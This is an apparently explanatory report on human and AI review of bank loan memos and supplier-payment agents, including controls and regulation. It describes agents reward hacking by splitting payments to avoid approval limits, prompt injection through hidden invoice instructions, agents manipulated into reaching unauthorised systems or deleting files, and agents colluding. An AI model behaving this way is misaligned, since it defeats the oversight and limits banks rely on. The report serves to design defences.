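One remedy for automation bias is to have every reviewer, not only the second reviewer of a large loan, record a view of the case before opening the memo. Bankers in the savings-bank experiment worked in this order, and they clearly didn't just copy the AI. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's rating first, so it doesn't show whether the order made the bankers more independent.

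If recording a view took ten minutes, it would cost the bank about $13 a memo, or $53,000 a month. At $5,000 per error, reviewers would have to catch 11 more errors a month to cover that cost, which means raising the detection rate from 70% to about 75%. That seems achievable, but the bank should first try the practice on larger loans, where each error costs more.

The bank already requires page references, and source links build on them by opening the tax return at the right line. The evidence on AI-written explanations is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which people relied too much on an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations, and another in which clear explanations helped people improve on the AI. A link to the borrower's document is safer than an explanation because it leads to evidence that the AI didn't produce. The bank can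 log whether reviewers open the links, though a click doesn't prove that they read the page.

Workload limits preserve the time reviewers need for a genuine review. Suppose the bank raised each reviewer's daily quota from 15 memos to 30, cutting the time for each memo from 30 minutes to 15. Under Lijo's search model, reviewers who catch 70% of errors in 30 minutes would catch about 45% in 15. The bank would save $80,000 a month in working time but miss 50 more errors, at a cost of $250,000. Real reviewers' catch rate might fall less, because they could skip the parts of a memo that are rarely wrong. The bank can also look for approvals that took only two minutes, but a long review time is little proof of a genuine review, since the reviewer may have left the memo open during lunch.

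The bank should also limit the number of warnings. If a program flags 40 trivial differences in every memo, reviewers will learn to dismiss every flag, including the occasional serious one. The bank could show the three most serious flags first and require a separate answer to each. Citigroup's software let users dismiss hundreds of warnings, of very different importance, with one click.

Rewards can give reviewers a reason to challenge an output, but they are easy to design badly. If the bank paid a bonus for every change, reviewers would make more unnecessary ones. An increase in false alarms from 2% to 4% of sound memos would cost another $38,000 a month, as much as the bank would gain by catching seven or eight more errors. A better approach is to have an experienced colleague judge a sample of challenges by the evidence available at the time. A reviewer who had a good reason to question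 the bakery's growth forecast should get credit even if the bakery later grows by 20%.

The experiments provide little evidence about how well rewards work, because both paid the professionals according to their results and neither had a group whose pay was fixed. They do show that a financial incentive isn't sufficient, because the professionals still didn't do better than the AI. Reviewers also need to be able to recognise errors, and a bonus doesn't give them that ability.

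The bank can also learn from the changes reviewers make. At the assumed rates, reviewers correctly change 140 memos a month and wrongly change 76. In total, they change 5.4% of all memos, and about a third of their changes are mistakes. If one reviewer changes only 1% of memos over a long period, that person can't be catching more than a fifth of the errors, because 5% of memos contain one. A reviewer who changes 6% might be excellent or might be changing the wrong memos, so the bank has to re-examine some of the changes to find out which.

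The bank can't tell from repayment records which refusals were mistakes, because applicants it turned away have no loans to repay. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment tended to prefer applicants from their own country, so the bank should also compare how reviewers treat different groups of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons for overriding an AI and receive data on their own performance and biases.

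### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A bank can't find out how well its reviewers perform by asking them. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, how much the professionals thought they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. One direct way to do this is to place known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the review queue and measure how often reviewers catch them.

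Suppose the bank makes copies of 100 sound memos, puts one material error into each and mixes them with the month's ordinary work. In one copy, the bakery's cash flow might be $210,000 instead of $120,000. Reviewers know that the bank seeds errors but not which memos contain them. They catch 70 of the 100, so the measured detection rate is 70%.

With another 100 seeded errors, the same reviewers might catch 65 or 76. The 95% confidence interval for their 70% catch rate, calculated with the Wilson method, is about 60% to 78%. If the real errors are as easy to find as the seeded ones, the bank misses between 44 and 80 of its 200 errors each month, which cost it between $220,000 and $400,000. The bank would need about 400 seeded errors to halve the width of these ranges.

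The result is much less informative about individuals. If a dozen reviewers share the 100 seeded errors, each receives about eight. Someone who catches five of eight has a measured rate of 63%, but the true rate could be from about 31% to 86%. The bank shouldn't use one month's results to decide on bonuses or dismissals. It could combine several months' results, or use the missed errors in training.

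Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose half of the 100 are traceable errors, of which reviewers catch 45, and half are judgment errors, of which they catch 25. The overall catch rate is 70%. But if three quarters of the errors in real memos are judgment errors, reviewers catch only 60% of them all (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50%). The bank should report a rate for each class and base the mix of seeded errors on those it has found in past memos, although it still can't seed a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

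Seeding may improve attention as well as measure it. Adding 100 seeded memos to the usual 4,000 raises the share with a material error from 5% to about 7%, so reviewers find something more often. If the assistant improved and only 0.5% of its memos were faulty, the same 100 would raise the share to about 3%. The bank can also tell reviewers within a day or two which seeded errors they missed, feedback they rarely get on real errors. The measured detection rate applies only while seeding continues, because reviewers may relax once it stops.

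The direct cost is small. Reviewing 100 extra memos takes 50 hours and costs $4,000, plus the time to write believable errors. The greater danger is that a seeded memo leads to a real loan. The bank should give each seeded copy a hidden identifier, have a program remove the copy after review whether or not the reviewer caught the error, and block any payment linked to it. The bank also needs to include some unaltered copies of memos that experts have confirmed as sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every memo would score 100%.

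## AI agents, and AI used to check AI

An AI agent produces a series of actions, some of which may take effect before anyone reviews them, whereas a loan memo reaches its reviewer as one finished document. According to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. A person can't usefully approve every step, so a firm has to choose where the agent must wait for a person's approval and limit what it can do in between.

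### Why approving every step breaks down

Suppose the invented bank also uses an agent to prepare payments to its own suppliers. The bank receives 1,000 invoices a month, and the agent takes about 30 steps for each, such as opening the email, reading the amount, looking up the supplier, finding the purchase order and searching for duplicates. If a person spent one minute approving each step, the approvals would take 500 hours a month. Employees would need only 250 hours to process the invoices by hand at 15 minutes each.

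The approvals would also be poor. If only one step in 1,000 is wrong, the approver's attention fades quickly because almost every step is sound. Yet rare errors add up over a long task. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the agent completes 97% of its 30-step tasks without an error, but would complete only 74% of 300-step tasks (0.999^300). Some of these errors would be harmless and the agent might correct others, so the share of wrong payments would be lower than the share of tasks with an error.

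A series of steps can also be harmful even if each step looks fine on its own. Suppose an agent reads an email announcing a supplier's new bank account, updates the supplier's record, and prepares a payment of $8,400 for a genuine invoice. A person who approves these steps separately might accept all three, even though together they match a common fraud in which a criminal poses as the supplier. Somebody needs to ask the supplier whether it really changed banks, but no approval request would prompt this because it isn't one of the agent's steps.

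### Where the supplier-payment agent must wait

The agent may read invoices, compare them with orders and delivery records, and prepare payments without asking anyone. The bank forbids it to create suppliers, change their bank details or open payroll records. In the situations below, the agent must wait for a person to act. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Who acts | What that person does | Cases a month | Hours |
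|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier or new bank account | Records clerk | Phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email or invoice | 40 | 10 |
| Invoice differs from the order or delivery record | Employee who ordered the goods | Confirms what arrived | 80 | 13 |
| Payment above $10,000 | Finance employee | Compares the payment with the contract | 100 | 17 |
| Payment above $50,000 | Another finance employee | Repeats the comparison separately | 15 | 2.5 |
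| Release of the day's payments | Payments clerk | Compares the batch with the list of approvals | 21 | 7 |

These checks take about 50 hours a month, a tenth of the time needed to approve every step. They also stop the fraud. The account number in the email doesn't match the supplier's record, and the agent can't change the record, so it passes the case to the clerk. The clerk phones the supplier, learns that it hasn't changed banks, and the $8,400 goes to the old account.

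The value limits have to cover more than single payments. An agent with the goal of clearing invoices quickly could split a $62,000 invoice into seven payments of less than $10,000, because small payments don't have to wait. The Financial Stability Board's draft lists *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without achieving the intended goal, as a cause of wrong actions by agents. The bank should add up all payments to a supplier over a month and cap the agent's daily total at, say, $500,000. An approval should apply to one amount and one account number, and lapse if the agent changes either.

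The bank should build these limits into its payment software, not just the agent's instructions, so that the agent can't exceed them even if someone manipulates it. For example, an invoice could contain hidden instructions to treat the supplier as already verified, an attack called *prompt injection*. DIGIT reports that when a large life insurer tested its agents, testers could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

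Restricted access to payments works on the same principle. The agent puts payments in a queue, and only the clerk can release them. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, describes financial infrastructure as a practical and reversible chokepoint for controlling agents. The bank can withdraw an agent's access and restore it later. Restricting payments protects only money, so the agent could still email a confidential contract to the wrong company.

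### Identity, logs and the stop switch

Each agent needs its own identity. If the supplier-payment agent used an employee's login, its actions would be recorded as the employee's, and the bank couldn't block the agent without blocking the employee too. A separate login also lets the bank give the agent only the permissions its task requires. The same should apply to any sub-agents the agent starts. Otherwise, it could pass a task it isn't allowed to do to a sub-agent with wider permissions.

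The Financial Stability Board suggests logging the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and what it treated as success. The agent's definition of success can reveal a misunderstanding that the payments alone would not. For example, an agent that logs success as "no unpaid invoices" may be paying disputed bills. For the other items, the bank should rely mainly on records from its other systems, because an agent's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

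Reviewers can also use logs to find actions that don't affect the result. If an agent pays the right amount to the right supplier but opens 300 customer files along the way, a test of the final payment would not detect the file access. The Board's draft says that firms should assess whether an agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal. It treats unusually wide access to data as a possible sign that the agent is exceeding its task.

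Using a stop switch can also cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among industry experts and academics, some of whom worried that switching off a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. The invented bank faces a smaller version of this problem, since it could lose its electricity if it pays a bill late. Its switch should stop the agent from preparing payments and hold those it has queued, but still let employees pay urgent bills by hand.

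Members also discussed how agents might act too quickly for people to escalate a problem or use the switch. The bank could therefore have a program pause the agent if it prepares more than 100 payments in an hour, about twice what it normally prepares in a day.

These limits can change over time. The bank could start by having a person approve every payment, though not every step, and raise the approval threshold to $10,000 after three months of good results. It should also decide in advance what would reverse the change. For instance, if a monthly sample contained two payments to wrong accounts, a person would again approve every payment until the bank found the cause.

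### How much human approval should remain

Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that firms probably can't count on having "a human in the loop for all agent actions". She added that agents may require more sophisticated governance. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech was partly about the near future, as Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, and shoppers' agents mainly recommended purchases that people then made themselves.

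At three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems do, but most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

In the Bank of England's February discussion, Consortium members expected human-in-the-loop control to become harder to maintain as agents move from back offices into markets. One member thought firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, because errors could become hard to detect from its outputs.

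Firms save money if supervisors accept fewer manual approvals, so their views deserve some caution. Neither they nor Breeden offered measurements. The supplier-payment example supports the firms' claim that approving every step is impractical, but not the removal of people from the decisions where they are most useful.

Morgan, who works for the software company Pega, argues in the *ABA Banking Journal* that experts must review AI output, and rules out "another AI agent" as the reviewer. Morgan also accepts that a bank could process card applications automatically, with people stepping in at certain risk thresholds or checking samples. This is compatible with Breeden's view, despite the apparent disagreement, because Breeden doubted only that a person could approve *all* of an agent's actions.

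People still disagree about whether an AI check can be the last one before money moves. It probably can for a $300 cleaning bill that matches its order and goes to the usual account, provided that people check a sample of such payments afterwards. If the payment were wrong, the loss would be small and the cleaner would probably return the money. A payment to a new account is riskier because the account may belong to a fraudster, who won't return it. Similarly, the Financial Stability Board's final guidance calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune.

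### What a second AI can check

The Financial Stability Board uses the term *AI-in-the-loop* for AI that helps people oversee other AI, for instance by sending them alerts. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

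A second AI can help with *recalculation* by reading the bakery's tax return without seeing the first model's figures. An ordinary program then compares the two sets of numbers. The program should also do the arithmetic, because it is cheaper than a language model and gives the same answer every time.

In *source comparison*, the second AI receives a claim and the document that should support it. Language models were almost always right in Vals AI's test of this task, but the testers had already selected the relevant excerpt. If the memo cites a page from the tax return of the owner's café, the second AI could confirm a figure that belongs to the wrong business. It should therefore have to identify the business, the year and the number.

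*Critique* means asking the second AI for weaknesses in the memo. Its response might include the question of why the bakery's sales grew by 20% and whether that could happen again. The question is useful even if the AI can't answer it, because the credit analyst may know about the rival that closed. But an AI told to find five weaknesses will usually list five even if the memo is sound, so the analyst needs to be free to dismiss them.

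For *alerts*, the second AI reads an agent's log while the agent works and sends warnings to an employee. An employee couldn't carefully read 30,000 entries a month but could investigate ten warnings that the supplier-payment agent had opened unrelated files.

The bank could divide the work as follows:

| Check | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, duplicate invoices, matching amounts | Ordinary program | A fixed rule gives the answer |
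| Whether a page supports a claim | AI, with people checking a sample | The evidence is on the page |
| Unusual actions in a log | AI raises alerts, a person investigates | The log is too long to read in full |
| Risks missing from a memo | AI suggests, a credit analyst judges | The answer depends on the business |
| New bank details | Person | The evidence is outside the documents |
| Exceptions to lending policy | Person with authority | The bank has to choose which risks to accept |

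### Why two models can make the same mistake

A second AI adds little as a check if it fails on the same cases as the first. Two models may have been trained on much of the same text and learned the same flawed methods of financial analysis from it. They may also receive the same blurred scan or ambiguous instruction. If the bank's template asks for "income" without saying whether it means sales or profit, both models may use sales.

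The first model's answer can also influence the model checking it. GPT-5 sometimes copied false ratings in Hu and Zhao's test, so a checker that reads a confident memo before the accounts may adopt the memo's conclusion. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the checker the accounts before the memo.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

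Suppose one model misreads 100 figures and a second model misreads 30 of the same ones. If both give the same wrong value in 60% of those 30 cases, comparing their outputs misses 18 errors. The comparison still flags the other 82, so it is well worth making. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers. Two models would seldom invent the same wrong number, but they could easily copy the same real number from the wrong line.

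A second model can still provide useful evidence. The OCBC researchers caught a misread date by combining a second model's answer with other signals. A second model will probably add more if it uses different documents, such as the bakery's bank deposits instead of its tax return.

The Consortium's members pointed out that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms even when the models differ. For example, if the memo assistant and its checker query the same supplier of company data, one wrong record affects both.

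Agents that work together can also cause one another to make mistakes. The Financial Stability Board warns in a draft that agents may collude, or may interact in unexpected ways even without colluding. The bank should therefore keep a checker out of the working agents' shared conversation and give it only the evidence it needs.

### Testing an AI checker before relying on it

The bank can test an AI checker with seeded errors, as it does its human reviewers. Both should examine the same memos separately, so the bank can see which errors each misses. The table shows invented results for 100 errors of each class.

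| Who caught the error | Traceable errors | Judgment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88 | 30 |
| Only the AI | 9 | 10 |
| Only the person | 2 | 20 |
| Neither | 1 | 40 |

The AI caught 97 traceable errors and the person caught 90. If the AI took over this work, the bank would miss only two of the errors the person caught. With a test of this size, the true share of traceable errors that only a person would catch could be as high as 7%, so the bank should collect more cases before it stops human tracing on large loans.

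For judgment errors, the same AI would be useful alongside the person but not as a replacement. Of 100 errors, the AI caught 40, the person caught 50, and together they caught 60, so both missed 40. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 30 (0.6 × 0.5 × 100). This suggests that the AI and the person tend to overlook the same errors, and more checks of the same kind would probably not find them.

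The bank should base the seeded errors on mistakes that employees and customers have found in past memos. Errors invented by the checker's own model might be the kind it easily detects. The bank should also include hostile documents, such as an invoice with hidden instructions for any AI reading it to report no problems.

False alarms can make an accurate checker useless. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the 3,800 sound memos, analysts would receive 380 false flags a month, which would take 63 hours to review at ten minutes each. If the real errors were split evenly between the two classes, the checker would also flag about 137 of the 200 faulty memos, so nearly three quarters of all flags would be wrong. Analysts might soon start dismissing flags without reading them.

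The bank can run the checker alongside the existing process for a month before letting it affect any decisions, and have experts examine the cases where it disagrees with the reviewers. They should also examine some memos that both the checker and the reviewers passed, since both may have missed the same error. A vendor's update to either the memo assistant or the checker can change which errors they share, so the bank should retest the two together after each update.

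## Who is responsible, and what rules require of human review

When the AI, the checking program and the analyst who reviews the memo all miss an error, the bank has to decide who is accountable. The analyst, the manager who owns the process and the bank share responsibility, but each can change different things.

| Who | At the invented bank | Answers for | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Credit analyst | The care taken over one memo | That memo |
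| Process owner | Head of small-business lending | Whether the checks work together | Quotas, templates, software, the documents that reviewers see |
| Firm | The bank | Legal duties to borrowers, investors and supervisors | Whether to use the AI at all |

The firm can rarely pass its legal duties on to an employee or supplier. If a vendor's model misreads the bakery's accounts, the bank may be able to claim compensation from the vendor under their contract, but the bakery's complaint is against the bank.

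### When a reviewer takes the blame

Suppose the analyst had accepted the 20% growth forecast, the bank had lent the full $440,000, and the bakery had defaulted a year later. The file would show the analyst's name, the date and the version of the memo. An investigator would already know that last year's growth came from a rival's closure, so the mistake would look obvious. But the loan officer, who knew about the closure, never wrote it down, and the analyst had only half an hour, a memo and three tax returns, none of which mentioned the rival.

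The head of lending could have prevented this by requiring loan officers to explain any large rise in sales. If the bank disciplines the analyst instead, the next memo will have the same gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the analyst's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, because this person protects the system by absorbing the blame.

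A missed error is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. An analyst who reviews 15 memos a day sees about 315 a month, of which 16 contain a material error. An analyst who catches 70% of those errors, the rate the bank assumes in its planning, still misses about five a month.

A fairer test is whether competent colleagues would have caught the error under the same conditions. The bank could put copies of the bakery's memo and file into ten other analysts' queues without telling them. If only one of the ten questions the growth forecast, the process is at fault. If nine do, the bank has a reason to look at the original review, though it should still check whether the memo was the analyst's 15th that day or the 30th.

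### United States: guidance for models, and a duty to give reasons

Until April 2026, the main US guidance on checking models was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC) then replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

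The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI but leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for those. SR 26-2 would therefore cover the invented bank's statistical model for predicting defaults but not the assistant that writes the memos, even though only the assistant can make up a personal guarantee.

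SR 26-2 describes *effective challenge* as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Many reviewers lack that standing. A junior analyst may correct 30 growth forecasts without persuading anyone to change the instruction that produces them. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor won't disclose its code or data.

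FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the agencies promised a separate request for information on AI, including generative AI and agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the OCC, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers ordinary AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order introduced the term. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

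The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, so it partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 leaves. It suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, the system's authority and the amount of human oversight. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text for employees. Certavixx Technologies asked the Financial Stability Board for a similar approach.

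According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework lets a bank choose between human approval beforehand and monitoring, based on the consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can reverse the action. Monitoring counts as human-on-the-loop only if the person has the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A clerk who watches a dashboard but can't stop a payment would not qualify. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Even so, a bank that can't answer an examiner's questions about its controls is in a weak position.

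*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations. Unnamed sources told Reuters that three federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous AI systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

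The force of such questions depends partly on what regulators may treat as unsafe or unsound. In August, the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on that subject. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

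Firms looking for a detailed list of controls can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed it with financial firms and public agencies. The voluntary framework contains 230 control objectives, and more of them apply to a firm as it uses more AI. It may help a bank notice that nobody is responsible for a process, but a bank could document every objective and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

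Brokers have a binding duty to supervise their business, whether an employee or an AI system does the work. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. The report suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record the model version used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. It also suggests that firms using AI agents consider where a person needs to be involved. These suggestions are ways to meet the existing duty and don't create a new one.

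Lenders have a more specific obligation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. They must normally tell an applicant their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can request them. The rule also covers business loans, with looser procedures for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $1 million. Those looser procedures don't apply to the bakery, which has sales of about $600,000.

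Under Regulation B, "Your score was too low" does not sufficiently explain a refusal, but "Cash flow too small for the proposed payments" would if that was the real reason. Generative AI makes the real reason harder to establish, because a language model asked afterwards why it recommended a refusal can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the recommendation. The reviewer's own record is safer evidence, if the reviewer really made the judgment. In the bakery's case, the bank offered $380,000 instead of $440,000. The bank must give reasons if the owner turns that offer down, but not if the owner accepts it, because then no refusal has occurred.

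Regulation B doesn't entitle a loan applicant to have a person review the application. A lender could use software alone to refuse loans and still comply, as long as it gave accurate reasons and didn't discriminate.

### European Union: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, which can include a refusal of credit. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

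A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against one version of this in December 2023. A German lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

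The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the automated decision, the applicant would have had to ask the lender for an explanation. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

The judgment concerned a score that one company supplies to another, and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It is still a warning to a lender whose employees nearly always follow the lender's own model. To show that the employees are really involved in decisions, the lender would need evidence beyond their signatures, such as the reasons they recorded and the cases in which they overruled the model.

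The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the design of the system. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Under Article 14, the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The *deployer*, which uses the system, must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

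Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every credit score. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, so a bank that wants two people to authorise large loans has to make that rule itself.

These rules were due to take effect for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

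A bank that builds a scoring system around another company's general-purpose model can be both provider and deployer. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine this arrangement in hiring. They conclude that the company that builds the final system is responsible for its compliance, even though it may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. Without that information, the people who use the system may also find it hard to oversee. In lending, a reviewer could likewise be responsible for spotting weaknesses that nobody had disclosed to the bank.

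The table applies the US and EU rules to two borrowers. The bakery is a company, and AI drafts the memo for its loan. The plumber is self-employed, and a scoring model refuses the $3,000 loan without human involvement.

| Rule | Bakery, $440,000 | Plumber, $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US guidance) | Outside its scope, because the AI is generative | Within its scope, mainly at large banks |
| Regulation B (US law) | Reasons for a refusal | Reasons for a refusal |
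| GDPR Article 22 (EU law) | Doesn't protect companies | Right to human intervention |
| AI Act Article 14 (EU law) | Doesn't cover the credit of companies | Human oversight from 2 December 2027 |

In the EU, the plumber's small loan therefore comes with more legal protection than the bakery's large one. That makes sense for laws that protect individuals, but a bank can't use its legal duties to judge where its own money is most at risk. The distinction between individuals and companies is also less clear in practice, because lenders to small companies often assess the owner's credit history as well, and the owner is an individual with rights under both EU laws.

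### United Kingdom and Singapore: named managers

UK financial regulation holds senior managers personally responsible for the processes they oversee. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager, provided they show he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no exception for work done by AI.

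Managers can be held personally responsible for how their bank supervises a supplier, as a case that didn't involve AI shows. In 2018, customers of the British bank TSB lost access to their accounts after a failed move to a new computer system. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

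"Reasonable steps" is a fairer standard than blaming whoever signed last, because it depends on what the manager knew and could do. Suppose the invented bank's head of lending halves the time for each review, and reviewers then catch 45% of seeded errors instead of 70%. A manager who sees that result and changes nothing would struggle to defend the decision. A manager who never measured the detection rate might have an easier excuse, which is a weakness of the standard unless regulators treat measuring it as a reasonable step.

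The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. The guidelines cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risk.

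### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its proposed "menu" of 12 practices in June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB issued its final guidance in October. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) notes that the first four practices cover governance across the organisation, including the role of the board and senior management. The rest cover the development and use of individual systems.

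The Board didn't intend the practices to be an international standard, as Orrick (2026) points out. It also didn't design them for the risks of frontier AI models, although some would help with those too. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors. A supervisor could, for example, ask why a bank has no list of its AI systems when an international body recommends keeping one. GFMA worried about this during the consultation and asked that nobody turn the practices or the case studies into prescriptive requirements. Its concern about the case studies is reasonable, because a control that suits a bank with 20 million payments a day may be useless to a small lender.

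### Output review or responsibility for the process?

Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human review of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They think firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used the technology.

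Suppose 60 of the invented bank's 200 monthly errors come from one instruction that makes the assistant project last year's growth forward. If reviewers catch half of them, the other 30 cost the bank $150,000 a month, and reviewers have to keep catching the same kind of error every month. Each reviewer sees only about five such memos a month, among some 300 others, and may never notice the pattern. A manager responsible for the whole process can have someone count the errors, find the instruction and change it once.

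But naming a responsible manager doesn't by itself reveal errors. The head of lending learns about the growth forecasts only if someone checks individual memos, either in the daily review or in a sample. Personal responsibility can also lead to the wrong controls. A manager who fears a fine may require a third signature on every memo, which documents caution but may catch few errors.

Another objection concerns the people a decision affects. Suppose the bank's software refuses 3,000 small personal loans a month and 98% of the refusals are justified. The manager may have met every target, but 60 people have wrongly lost a loan. If the plumber is one of them, the plumber needs someone who will look at the new repair contract that the software didn't know about and who has the power to grant the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR protects this interest, and a firm can't comply by showing that its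 process is well run.

Such a person doesn't have to review every refusal. At half an hour each, that would take 1,500 hours a month, compared with 150 hours for appeals if 10% of refused applicants appeal. But if only 20 of the 60 wrongly refused applicants appeal and all of them succeed, the other 40, who may assume the computer was right, still go without a loan. The process owner therefore has to check a sample of uncontested refusals and, when a successful appeal reveals a general fault, find the other applicants it affected.

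The regulators' claim is therefore a convincing criticism of firms that rely on output review alone, but it doesn't justify abolishing individual review. The two kinds of responsibility can also conflict. Every successful appeal makes the lending process look worse, so a head of lending whose bonus depends on its error rate has a reason to discourage appeals. The person who decides appeals should therefore report to someone other than the head of lending.

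## How automation changes the number of reviewers

AI writes in minutes a memo that took an analyst most of a day, so a bank that uses it will probably need fewer staff in total, but it may need more reviewers. The usual argument for cutting staff is that the bank can let most of its memo writers go and keep the few people who checked their work. This assumes that the bank handles the same number of memos, that each review takes as long as it used to, that the memos contain no more errors, and that the writers weren't also checking the memos.

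### Counting the staff

The number of people a task needs follows from three numbers:

*staff = volume × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person*

The invented bank expects 120 productive hours a month from each employee. A reviewer can review 15 memos on a day with no other work, which would be about 315 a month, but holidays, training and meetings reduce this to 240.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI, double volume, slower review |
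|---|---|---|---|
| Memos a month | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Drafting or preparation per memo | 6 hours | 0.25 hours | 0.25 hours |
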